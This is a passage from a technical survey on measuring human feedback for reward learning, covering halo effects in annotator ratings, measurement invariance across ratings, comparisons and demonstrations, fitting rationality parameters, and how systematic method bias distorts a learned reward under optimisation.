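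Comparing scores from the same person with scores from different people can show how much of a correlation comes from individual raters. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from ratings of news summaries by 17 AI systems. Three experts had scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The researchers treated each expert as a method and correlated the systems' scores. Averaging the published correlations by type gives:

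| Scores compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same quality, different experts | 0.70 |
| Different qualities, same expert | 0.47 |
| Different qualities, different experts | 0.49 |

The second figure is about the same as the third, so there is no sign that each expert formed a personal impression of a system and let it affect all four scores. That would have made the second figure higher. The experts still failed to separate some of the qualities. One expert's fluency scores matched the other experts' relevance scores (0.74 and 0.72) better than their fluency scores (0.53 and 0.63), which violates the second criterion.

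Coherence and relevance also correlated at 0.65 to 0.71 within each expert's scores, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were rating one underlying characteristic under two names. Their matrix can't confirm this because all three experts read the same summaries and used the same scale, so a halo effect that influenced all of them equally would produce the same pattern as a real connection between the qualities. With only 17 systems, the individual correlations are also imprecise, and averaging over 100 articles per system hides errors in scoring particular summaries.

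### When good replies are good in several ways

High correlations between scores for different qualities are not evidence of halo on their own, because the qualities often occur together. A capable model tends to write replies that are accurate, relevant and well organised, and a weak one tends to fail at all three, so even an annotator who judged every quality perfectly would give highly correlated scores. Sunkavalli (2026) makes this point about student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Trained raters' scores for separate traits of the essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, but strong writers are good at most aspects of writing, so the scores would correlate even without halo.

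Researchers have tried to remove the real connection between traits statistically. Sunkavalli fitted a model that estimates each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, then correlated what remained of the trait scores. For the same human raters, the remaining correlation was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included AI judges. In the model with both, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set of essays, although an earlier comparison across different essays had suggested the reverse.

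An experiment can separate the two explanations more directly by changing one quality of a reply, keeping another fixed, and measuring whether ratings of the fixed quality change. If they do, the cause can't be that good replies are good in several ways, because the quality being rated stayed the same.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included an attention check in which crowd workers rated replies that a model had written for a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no more likely to be factually wrong or to contradict themselves, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched replies. They didn't mark more repetition or worse formatting, perhaps because these are easy to see. A halo effect seems to have influenced the judgments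 that took the most effort to check.

A second experiment varied tone. The researchers gave chatbots a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the three researchers checked a subset of the replies more carefully themselves:

| Instructed tone | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
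|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(These figures leave out replies that refused the request.)

The crowd workers ranked the three tones by accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers. They considered the authoritative replies the most accurate, though these were probably the least accurate, or at best no better than the rest. The cautious replies were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no such effect on how many errors the workers found, so they apparently trusted replies because of their confident tone.

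The researchers' own labels are the weak point, because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 replies for each tone. In samples that small, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why the crowd workers found a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in the authoritative replies. The chatbots date from 2023, but the finding concerns the people who judged them. In the liver test example, the confident reassurance that makes reply B false could also raise its accuracy rating.

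Hosking and colleagues also collected overall quality scores from two groups, one that had just checked the same replies for errors and one that had not. For almost every type of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the first group's quality scores than with the second's. The researchers attribute this to priming, saying that looking for errors made people weigh them more heavily. A halo effect would produce the same result, since someone who dislikes a reply may both mark more errors and give it a lower score. Either way, collecting both judgments from one person makes the two look more closely related than they are.

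Separating the judgments should therefore weaken the correlation, which is easy to test with AI judges. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score the same essays on five skills, all at once or with a separate request for each skill. Separate requests lowered the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops in five of the six models. The essays hadn't changed, so roughly half of the original figure came from scoring the skills together. The rest could reflect a real relationship between the skills or a halo effect that remains when they are scored separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. With human annotators, a developer could collect ratings of each quality on a different day or assign each quality to a different group.

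For warmth and accuracy, the most informative design would use four versions of one reply: accurate and impersonal, accurate and warm, false and impersonal, false and warm. Warmth and accuracy are then unrelated by construction, however closely they go together in ordinary replies. Each annotator should see only one version, because seeing several would reveal what had changed. Suppose the average accuracy ratings came out like this:

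| | Impersonal | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| False | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The accurate version is rated 1.8 points higher than the false one on average, so the ratings do track accuracy. But warmth also adds 0.4 points to the accurate version and 0.8 to the false one, although it has no bearing on whether either is true. If high correlations in ordinary ratings came entirely from replies that were good in several ways, warmth would not change these ratings.

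The design also works for other kinds of feedback. In comparisons, annotators could pick the more accurate of two replies, with warmth added to one of them at random. For corrections, the researcher could count how often editors removed the false assurance from the warm version and from the impersonal one. If warmth raised accuracy ratings but didn't change what editors fixed, the halo effect would be specific to ratings. If editors also removed the false assurance less often from the warm version, the two kinds of feedback would agree but share an error. The design doesn't work for demonstrations, because annotators write the replies themselves.

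The edits have to change only what the researcher intends, which is difficult with language. Making a reply warmer can lengthen it or soften a warning. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 types of edit, each meant to damage one quality of a text, such as misspelling words to harm its grammar or swapping a name to make it contradict its source. People then checked which qualities each edit affected. The AI judges of the time, including GPT-4, confused the qualities. GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities also correlated more highly than human experts' scores did, and its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for another quality better than their scores for the same one.

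A test for halo isn't enough on its own, because an annotator who gave every reply a 4 for accuracy would pass it. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes after a small edit that should. They tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators decided which edits made a claim go too far. With the judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

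All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim became broader, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than when it became more certain, such as when an edit removed "may". The difference was about 12 percentage points. Training a reward model on such verdicts would do little to make it score hedged claims above overconfident ones, and the crowd workers' trust in authoritative replies would also work against hedged claims.

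## Testing whether two kinds of feedback differ only in scale

An annotator can distinguish accuracy from warmth in both her ratings and her comparisons, yet give accuracy more weight relative to warmth in one than in the other. The multitrait-multimethod matrix doesn't detect this difference because it correlates the scores for each quality, not how much each one counts towards her overall judgment. A developer who pools ratings with comparisons needs the two sets of weights to match, apart from a difference in scale.

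### Levels of invariance

Psychologists have a formal version of this requirement. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, considers a test that several groups of people take. The test is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where w is the latent quantity, v is the group, and F is the probability of a score of x or lower. In other words, two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A maths test full of questions about baseball would fail, because people who know the sport would outscore equally able people who don't.

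For human feedback, w is the latent reward and v is the method of asking. The definition can't apply directly to the raw answers, because a 4 out of 5 and a choice of reply A aren't scores on the same scale. Researchers can instead compare the parameters that link the answers to the latent quantity. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead*, give the usual equation for one test question:

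answer = intercept + loading · latent quantity + noise

The loading expresses how strongly the answer depends on the latent quantity. Metric invariance requires equal loadings across groups, strong invariance adds equal intercepts, and strict invariance adds equally variable noise. In reward learning, the levels up to strong invariance become three questions about two kinds of feedback:

1. Do the same features matter?
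2. Do they have the same relative weights?
3. Is the zero point the same?

If both kinds of feedback were equally noisy, they would have the same rationality coefficient, β. Developers don't need them to be, because a person isn't expected to steer a robot arm as precisely as she compares two videos of it.

The zero point separates replies worth giving from replies worse than silence, so it matters whenever a system can decline to answer or stop early. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons depend only on the difference between two rewards. They therefore can't reveal the zero point, since rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as −1 and −2.

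Whether a thumbs-down puts a reply below zero depends on the annotator's cutpoints, the reward levels that separate one rating from the next. Adding 3 to every reward and every cutpoint doesn't change the probability of any rating, so ratings alone don't determine the zero point. Researchers can fix it by including an option that is worth zero by definition, such as giving no reply. If an annotator prefers reply A to no reply in a comparison but gives A a thumbs-down, the two methods have different zero points.

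### Same values or different values

Suppose a researcher knows how accurate and how warm each reply is, and estimates how much an annotator's feedback depends on each quality. Her comparisons give a weight of 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, or (2, 1) for short. The table shows how often someone with these weights, or with two other sets, would pick the more accurate of two replies:

| Pair of replies | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, −0.5) |
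|---|---|---|---|
| One is more accurate by 1 unit, the other warmer by 1 unit | 73% | 88% | 92% |
| One is more accurate by 1 unit, the other warmer by 3 units | 27% | 12% | 97% |

The weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) give the higher score to the same reply in each pair, because under both a unit of accuracy is worth two units of warmth. They differ only in how consistently the person chooses. The weights (2, −0.5) are not a positive multiple of (2, 1), and they represent different values because warmth now counts against a reply.

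Comparing the raw weights would be misleading. Accuracy has a weight of 2 in both (2, 1) and (2, −0.5), which looks like agreement, but weights of 2 and 4 in the pair that does agree. The estimated weights depend on both people's values and how consistently they give feedback, because a noisier method shrinks every weight by the same factor. A researcher can't separate these effects with one kind of feedback, but with two kinds can estimate how noisy one is relative to the other.

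Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, suggest plotting one method's weights against the other's as a quick check. If the methods differ only in scale, the points fall on a straight line through the origin. For example, if one method gives weights of (2, 1) and the other gives (4, 2), the points are (2, 4) and (1, 2), which lie on a line with a slope of 2. Real estimates contain sampling error, so the points never line up perfectly, and a researcher needs to test whether they miss the line by more than chance would explain.

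### The likelihood-ratio test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published such a test in 1993. Its hypothesis is that the weights from two methods differ only by a scale factor. Suppose annotators made 800 comparisons and gave 400 ratings. The researcher fits models by maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the total logarithmic loss with its sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean a better fit.

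1. Fitting weights to the comparisons alone gives a log-likelihood of −480.
2. Fitting weights to the ratings alone gives −510, for a total of −990.
3. Fitting one set of weights to everything, but letting the ratings have their own scale, gives −994.
4. The test statistic is twice the loss of fit, or 2 × (994 − 990) = 8.

Sharing the weights can't improve the fit, so the researcher checks whether a statistic of 8 is larger than chance would produce. The separate models have four weights in total. The pooled model has one parameter fewer, with two weights and one relative scale, so the test has one degree of freedom. With K features, it would have K − 1. The cutpoints for the ratings appear in both the separate and pooled models, so they don't affect the count. If the methods differed only in scale, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 8 about 0.5% of the time. The researcher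 therefore rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level.

Hensher and colleagues note that different values could cause a rejection, but so could different choice sets or different rules for choosing. For instance, an annotator who finds it hard to write warmly could fail the test even if her demonstrations and comparisons reflect the same values. The usual calculation also treats every answer as independent, so the habits of a few prolific annotators could cause a rejection.

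Results from this test have been surprisingly favourable to the idea of shared values. Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen applications, mostly in transport, marketing and environmental economics, with few serious rejections. In one, Morikawa (1994) compared Dutch travellers' actual choices between train and car with their answers to a survey that asked how strongly they preferred one option to another. The weights from the two sources were proportional, and the survey's relative scale was 0.27, meaning that the standard deviation of the noise was nearly four times as large in the survey answers as in the actual choices. Hensher and colleagues argue that many published differences between methods are probably differences in noise that researchers mistook for differences in preference.

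A difference in scale can't explain the preference reversals psychologists have found, because changing the scale never changes which option a person is more likely to pick. Travellers may have steadier preferences about trains and cars than students have about unfamiliar bets. But methods can also pass the test when they don't agree.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, demonstrate the problem with a survey of 318 people about projects to offset damage to marine wildlife. They separated the 68 people who seemed to have answered at random from the other 250, then tested whether the two groups had the same preferences. When the scale could differ between the groups, the test statistic was 8.34, below the threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom, so the test did not reject shared preferences. The estimated scale for the random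 group was 0.00000002. Multiplying any weights by almost zero gives almost zero, so random answers are compatible with any set of values.

A less extreme difference is harder to detect. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four features. The first group cared about all four features, while the second cared about only two and made noisier choices. The test found no difference beyond scale, with a statistic of 0.02 and a relative scale of 0.32. Multiplying the first group's smaller weights by 0.32 brought them too close to zero for the data to show a difference.

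They also analysed a survey in which the same people answered in two ways, which is closer to comparing kinds of feedback. Fifty-two members of fishing organisations in Chile saw lists of reasons for not monitoring protected areas and picked the most and least important reasons in each list. The two sets of choices differed significantly when they were assumed to have the same scale, but not when their scales could differ (the test statistic was 6.39, below the threshold of 11.07). The scale of the least-important choices was then 0.37 times that of the most-important choices.

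The fishers may have had one set of priorities and taken less care when picking the least important reason. But one reason scored 0.69 above the baseline in the most-important choices and 0.16 below it in the least-important choices, and with so few people, the test had little power to tell a real change in priorities from noise. Further modelling suggested that only about a quarter of the respondents had systematic views about most of the reasons. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the scale for every group along with the rescaled weights. For human feedback, passing the test means little if one kind of feedback has a scale near zero or weights too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

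### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

If two kinds of feedback differ only in scale, giving each its own β corrects for the difference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), is the fullest study of this remedy. Earlier systems often set β to a fixed value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback.

In a calibration phase, the researchers give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. They then use that β to infer an unknown reward. They tested the method on a grid of 100 tiles in four colours, with a reward for each colour and a goal in one corner. For each kind of feedback, they calibrated β on four reward functions with five pieces of feedback each, then inferred the unknown reward from five new pieces. They measured how much reward the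 resulting behaviour lost, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random movement.

They first simulated people whose random mistakes followed the model exactly. For demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing it. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming β = 1.

Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks a reply that is worse by 1 unit. Under her true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if β = 1 but only 0.7% if β = 5. A system that assumes β = 5 will treat her mistake as strong evidence against her true reward. If she makes no mistakes, a low β leaves the system less certain than it could be. The researchers recommend a low guess when no good estimate is available.

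They then simulated people with three systematic biases:

- Myopia: the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- Extremal bias: the person concentrates on the most intense moments and neglects the rest.
- Optimism: the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. (The researchers also simulated pessimism, the reverse.)

Fitting β to demonstrations helped with myopia and extremal bias. When simulated people had both, the average loss fell from 0.37 with β = 1 to 0.11, close to the 0.05 achieved with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons, but the improvement for myopic emergency stops was slight and not significant. In many settings, a perfect model of the bias still did much better than a fitted β.

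Fitting β didn't help when the bias was optimism. The best β varied with the reward function, so a value fitted during calibration didn't reliably suit a new reward. When the bias was strong, no combination of reward and β described the behaviour well, and the wrong rewards fitted it about as well as the true one. The random-error model closely matched extremely myopic behaviour, but the system still couldn't identify the reward behind it because many rewards matched equally well.

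A system that chooses what to ask also needs β to choose well. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when people made few errors, and comparisons were better when people made many, even when both kinds had the same β. A very noisy demonstrator may do any of a huge number of uninformative things, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative.

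Finally, seven people aged 21 to 58 gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers tested each reward function using a β fitted to that person's feedback on the other four.

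Fitting β significantly improved what the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may be too small.

The study shows that a separate β for each kind of feedback is useful when one kind is harder to give than another. It can't show whether the kinds share a reward, because participants had the reward on screen throughout. Someone who can follow a table of points equally well in demonstrations and comparisons might still weigh accuracy and warmth differently when she writes a reply than when she chooses between replies. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt a calibration reward may be difficult in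 other settings.

### What a fitted β can't repair

Multiplying a set of weights by a single number doesn't change their ratio. Suppose the annotator's latent reward has weights (2, 1), but a side-by-side layout makes her choose as if they were (2, −0.5). A developer calibrates β on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair in the earlier table. She picks the more accurate reply in 92% of the first kind and 97% of the second, although her latent reward favours the warmer reply in the second. Raising β improves the fit to the first kind but worsens the fit to the second by slightly more, so the best β is 0.

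The system then gives her comparisons no weight, as if she had answered at random. But she answered very consistently, and her choices contain good information about how much she values accuracy.

Calibrating on pairs of equally warm replies could give a worse result. The distorted weight on warmth would have no effect, so the developer would find that β = 1 fits perfectly. The system would then treat her comparisons as reliable and go on to learn from them that she dislikes warmth. A β fitted on one set of examples measures her reliability on those examples, and may not apply to replies that differ in another quality.

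### Letting the method change more than the scale

Richer models allow each method to have its own effects on the weights. In a factor model with method terms, the reward that a kind of feedback seems to follow is

apparent weights = scale · (shared weights + method shift)

This can describe the annotator who weighs warmth differently depending on the layout. But two kinds of feedback can't determine both the shared weights and the shifts. Suppose ratings imply weights of (2, 1), comparisons imply (2, −0.5), and their scales are equal. The shared weights are (2, 0.25) if the researcher assumes that the shifts average out to zero, and (2, 1) if she assumes that ratings are undistorted. Both fit the data equally well, but the second would train a much warmer chatbot. More kinds of feedback help only if the researcher also has a reason to assume something about how their shifts are related.

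Item response models, which psychometricians developed for tests, put ratings and forced choices into one system. They extend the cutpoint model of ratings to choices, so that the annotator picks whichever reply makes the better impression on her, error included. With normally distributed errors,

P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the error for each reply. This allows some replies to be harder to judge than others. If A is better by 1 unit and both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, she picks A 92% of the time. If one reply is a dense clinical summary whose error has a standard deviation of 2, the figure falls to 69%. A researcher can estimate the weights separately for ratings and choices, then test whether forcing them to be equal makes the fit worse.

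Many methods skip that test. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) assumes that each item has a single value that generates both thumbs-up ratings and comparisons, which makes the two convenient to combine. The paper also describes a more flexible model that estimates a separate probability for every pair of items, but notes that it isn't clear how to combine ratings with comparisons under it.

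Differences between people also complicate the test. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both the overall scale and the individual weights vary from person to person. Davis and colleagues cite a warning that even a model of this type may be unable to tell variation in scale from variation in weights.

### One health value from four questions

Health economists faced a similar problem before AI developers did. They need numbers for how good or bad it is to live with a condition, so that they can compare treatments, and they have several ways of asking:

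- Visual analogue scale: mark the condition on a line from the worst state to the best.
- Time trade-off: how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the condition?
- Standard gamble: what risk of death would you accept for a cure?
- Person trade-off: how many people with this condition would you have to help for it to be worth as much as helping a given number with another?

The answers differ, partly because each question brings in other attitudes. Someone who dislikes risk will accept only a small chance of death, which makes the condition look mild. Salomon and Murray (2004), in *A multi-method approach to measuring health-state valuations*, had people answer all four kinds of question about a range of conditions. They then estimated a core value for each condition and the functions that convert it into answers to each question.

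As a simplified example, suppose a condition has a core value of 0.7, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. If a person discounts the future at 5% a year, ten years with the condition are worth about 6.4 healthy years to her, so the time trade-off gives 0.64. If her dislike of risk makes her standard gamble answer the square root of the core value, that answer is 0.84. One core value, one discount rate and one attitude to risk explain both answers. Rescaling one set of answers would not reproduce the other across many conditions, because the square root raises low values proportionally more than high ones.

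This is the most direct precedent for learning one reward from several kinds of feedback while modelling each kind's distortions. It also fits Meredith's suggestion that biased test questions probably depend on latent variables that the test's designers didn't mean to measure. Dislike of risk is a real attitude, but it distorts a measurement only when the researcher wants to measure something else. An annotator's wish to teach the system might similarly distort her demonstrations.

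Nord, Menzel and Richardson (2006), in *Multi-method approach to valuing health states*, object that the core values are only ordinal. They can rank conditions, but the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning, so economists can't use them to weight years of life.

In the simplified example, if every core value were squared and the gamble followed the fourth root instead of the square root, the predicted answers to the gamble would be the same, but the condition's core value would be 0.49 instead of 0.7. We can choose between the two versions only by making assumptions about the form of the functions, for the gamble or for the other questions.

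Salomon's *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* instead estimates the gaps in value between health states from rankings alone. As with Bradley-Terry, information about the gaps must come from a model of how much people's rankings vary, so the estimates are only as good as that model. The same objection applies to reward learning whenever the size of rewards matters as well as their order.

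### If strict invariance almost never holds

A sceptic could say that these tests set an impossible standard. If ordinary cognitive tests can't meet it, ratings and demonstrations are unlikely to. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing groups, but even Meredith's own example fails it. He analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men in their early fifties. A model that attributed all the differences between the sexes to three underlying abilities, with equal noise for both, fitted poorly (p = 0.002). The fit was fully satisfactory only when he let the average scores on some tests, and the variability of some others, differ between the sexes for reasons unrelated to those abilities.

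One response is to stop pooling different kinds of feedback. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, STONIC, that elicited values from language models through four different formats. Its developers had decided to combine the formats only if results from one carried over to another on the same items, but the results didn't carry over. The median rank correlation between a questionnaire and free-text answers from the same model was just 0.04. STONIC tested language models rather than people, but AI developers could apply the same rule to human feedback. If the results didn't carry over there either, they would have to choose one kind of feedback and lose whatever the others reveal.

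Partial invariance offers a compromise. A researcher keeps the weights that match across methods and frees the ones that don't. Suppose ratings and comparisons gave these weights:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Safety | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |

Every weight except the one on warmth doubles, so comparisons seem to have twice the scale. A developer could pool the evidence about the other four features and decide separately how much warmth should count.

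With only two features, we can't tell which weight differs between the two kinds of feedback. If ratings give weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and comparisons give 2 and 0.5, the comparisons may halve the weight of warmth, or they may double the weight of accuracy and be half as consistent overall. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices. Cheung (2025) lists several procedures for finding which parameters differ, including the alignment method, which looks for a solution in which most parameters nearly match and a few differ a lot. That solution will be misleading if one kind of feedback changes most of the weights a little.

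The other reply is that the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance. The test statistic grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a developer with millions of comparisons will reject invariance over trivial differences. In the earlier example, sharing the weights reduced the log-likelihood by 4 over 1,200 answers, which lowers the typical probability of an answer by about 0.3%. A serious conflict could still produce an average this small if most pairs had a clear winner and only a few required a choice between accuracy and warmth.

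General measures of similarity can also mislead. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared language models' questionnaire answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees, using measures including Tucker's φ. This is the cosine of the angle between two sets of loadings, and it is 1 when they differ only in scale. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models had a φ within the range produced by shuffling the questions. Loadings that are all positive produce a high φ even when they don't correspond. For example, φ is 0.8 for the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), although accuracy has the larger weight in the first set and warmth has the larger weight in the second.

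For reward learning, it is more useful to measure how often two sets of weights would pick different replies. If differences in accuracy and warmth between replies are unrelated, normally distributed and equally large on average, the weights (2, 1) and (2, 0.9) would pick different replies in about 1.3% of pairs. With enough data, a test would reject the claim that these two sets differ only in scale, but few developers would need to care. The weights (2, 1) and (2, −0.5) would pick different replies in about 23% of pairs.

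## When a feedback method distorts the learned reward

Knowing how often two sets of weights pick different replies doesn't tell a developer how much harm the wrong set would do. That depends on what the system does with the learned reward, which we can write as

learned reward = r + m

where r is the latent reward and m is whatever the method of asking added. For the annotator whose weights of (2, 1) look like (2, −0.5) in a side-by-side layout, m is −1.5 times the warmth of the reply.

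Method variance, the variation in feedback that comes from how it was collected, does harm when it is systematic, when it depends on features that the system can change, and when developers optimise the system hard against the learned reward. Random mistakes average out with enough data, but if a layout makes warmth look bad to every annotator, more data won't reduce the error it causes.

Some systematic effects of a feedback method are harmless. If an annotator marks every reply half a point lower on Friday afternoons, the order of those replies doesn't change, and a chatbot can't affect which day she reads them. But it can change its warmth, length and confidence, so training will shift these in whichever direction the method's bias rewards.

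A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that merely happened to accompany good behaviour in the data. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested this on tasks including assistive feeding and itch scratching, and found that rewards learned from comparisons were highly sensitive to such features.

### Choosing the best of 64 replies

A simple way to optimise against a reward model is to generate many replies and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a chatbot writes 64 replies to a prompt, with latent rewards drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect reward model would give the best reply the highest score, and that reply's latent reward would be on average 2.34 above the mean.

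A reward model that scores r + m picks the reply with the highest sum. If m is also normal, the average gain in latent reward is

gain = 2.34 · cov(r, r + m) / sd(r + m)

Suppose m is independent of r and has the same variance. The covariance is 1 and the standard deviation of the sum is √2, so the gain is 2.34 / 1.41 = 1.66. The developer loses about 30% of the possible improvement, which may be tolerable.

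Suppose m has twice the standard deviation of r and correlates with it at −0.5. This could happen if annotators were strongly drawn to reassurance and the most reassuring replies tended to be the least accurate. The covariance between r and m is −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1, which cancels the variance of r. The gain is therefore zero, and choosing the top reply out of 64 is no better than choosing one at random.

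| Standard deviation of m | Correlation with r | Rise in learned reward | Gain in latent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4.06 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 3.14 | −1.05 |

The learned reward rises most in the case where the latent reward doesn't rise at all, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would think the useless reward model was the best of the four.

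When distortions are rare and large, drawing more replies can turn a gain into a loss, whereas with normal distributions it only makes the gain or loss larger. Suppose one reply in 50 contains a trick that lowers its latent reward by 2 but raises its learned reward by 8, and the learned reward is otherwise perfect. Among four replies, there is an 8% chance that at least one contains the trick, and choosing the top-scoring reply gains 0.80 in latent reward on average. Among 64 replies, the chance rises to 73%, and the same reward model produces an average loss of 0.55.

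Reinforcement learning can search much further than 64 samples. *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* argues mathematically that a policy trained this way can have no worst-case guarantee under many, perhaps most, reasonable definitions of safety.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

Part of m can come from the developer's model of the annotator. Freedman and colleagues compared several ways of getting the choice set wrong, using simulated demonstrations in gridworlds with patches of lava. The average loss, compared with using the right choice set, was highest when the system wrongly included the best demonstration, which the person couldn't give, and also left out some that she could. That loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the system made only the first mistake. Most of the difference came from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

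In those cases, the person gave the best demonstration she could, but it was the worst of the options the system assumed she had. For example, suppose an annotator values warmth but can't write warmly. She can write only reply C, the cold clinical summary, or a bare table of lab values, which is colder still, so she writes C. A system that assumes she could have written A, B or C puts the probability that she values accuracy at 0.88, even though she actually values warmth.

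Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it barely helps in this example. If the table has a reward of 2 for someone who values accuracy and −1 for someone who values warmth, adding the table to the assumed set lowers the probability only to 0.86. Removing A and B from the set, since she couldn't write them, returns the probability to 0.5.

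*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that a slightly wrong model of people can lead to a very wrong reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the learned one. Such a person is unlikely to exist, because the proof constructs her by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data.

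The hopeful result in the same paper requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person turn away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. In its precise form (strong log-concavity), this assumption gives

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the divergence between how the person behaves and how the model says she behaves, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c expresses how sharply the probability of her behaviour peaks around one reward.

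The experiments support this. In one, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in a gridworld, and in another they were too short-sighted. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers made the model of the player more like these players, the error in the learned reward fell steadily.

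This is good news for anyone trying to improve models of people, but a bad model can still be unsafe. The bound permits a large error when D is large, as it is for an annotator whose layout reverses her apparent view of warmth. The experiments also used only demonstrations and involved recovering only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of an irrational person did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

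### Mistaken beliefs read as preferences

Someone who steers a robot away from a shortcut may dislike the shortcut, or she may wrongly think that the floor there is slippery. A system that assumes she knows the floor is dry will infer that she prefers the longer route.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether beliefs like this affect feedback. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The map showed either dry grass or ice. They then randomly assigned participants to be told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The elf's goal stayed the same, and participants never saw it walk, so they couldn't learn from seeing it fall.

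Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge. They then chose between pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points on them, and stopped routes by placing obstacles, which worked like an off switch. The researchers scored all three kinds of feedback by how closely the results resembled the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

The instructions changed both the participants' beliefs and their feedback. The effects in the paper add up to a shift of about one standard deviation towards the cautious routes after the warning, on both grass and ice. Participants' risk ratings accounted for roughly 56% of the effect on grass and 33% on ice. That split is less certain than the total, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, and some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about which routes to draw.

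The size of the effect didn't differ significantly between comparisons, corrections and stops. This doesn't prove that the effect was equal, but it counts against the idea that a developer can avoid the influence of a false belief by switching to another kind of feedback. Anyone checking these participants' comparisons against their corrections would have found that they agreed, whatever the ground was really like. Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so we don't know how large the resulting error in a learned reward would be. Their warning was also blunter than most misconceptions annotators have.

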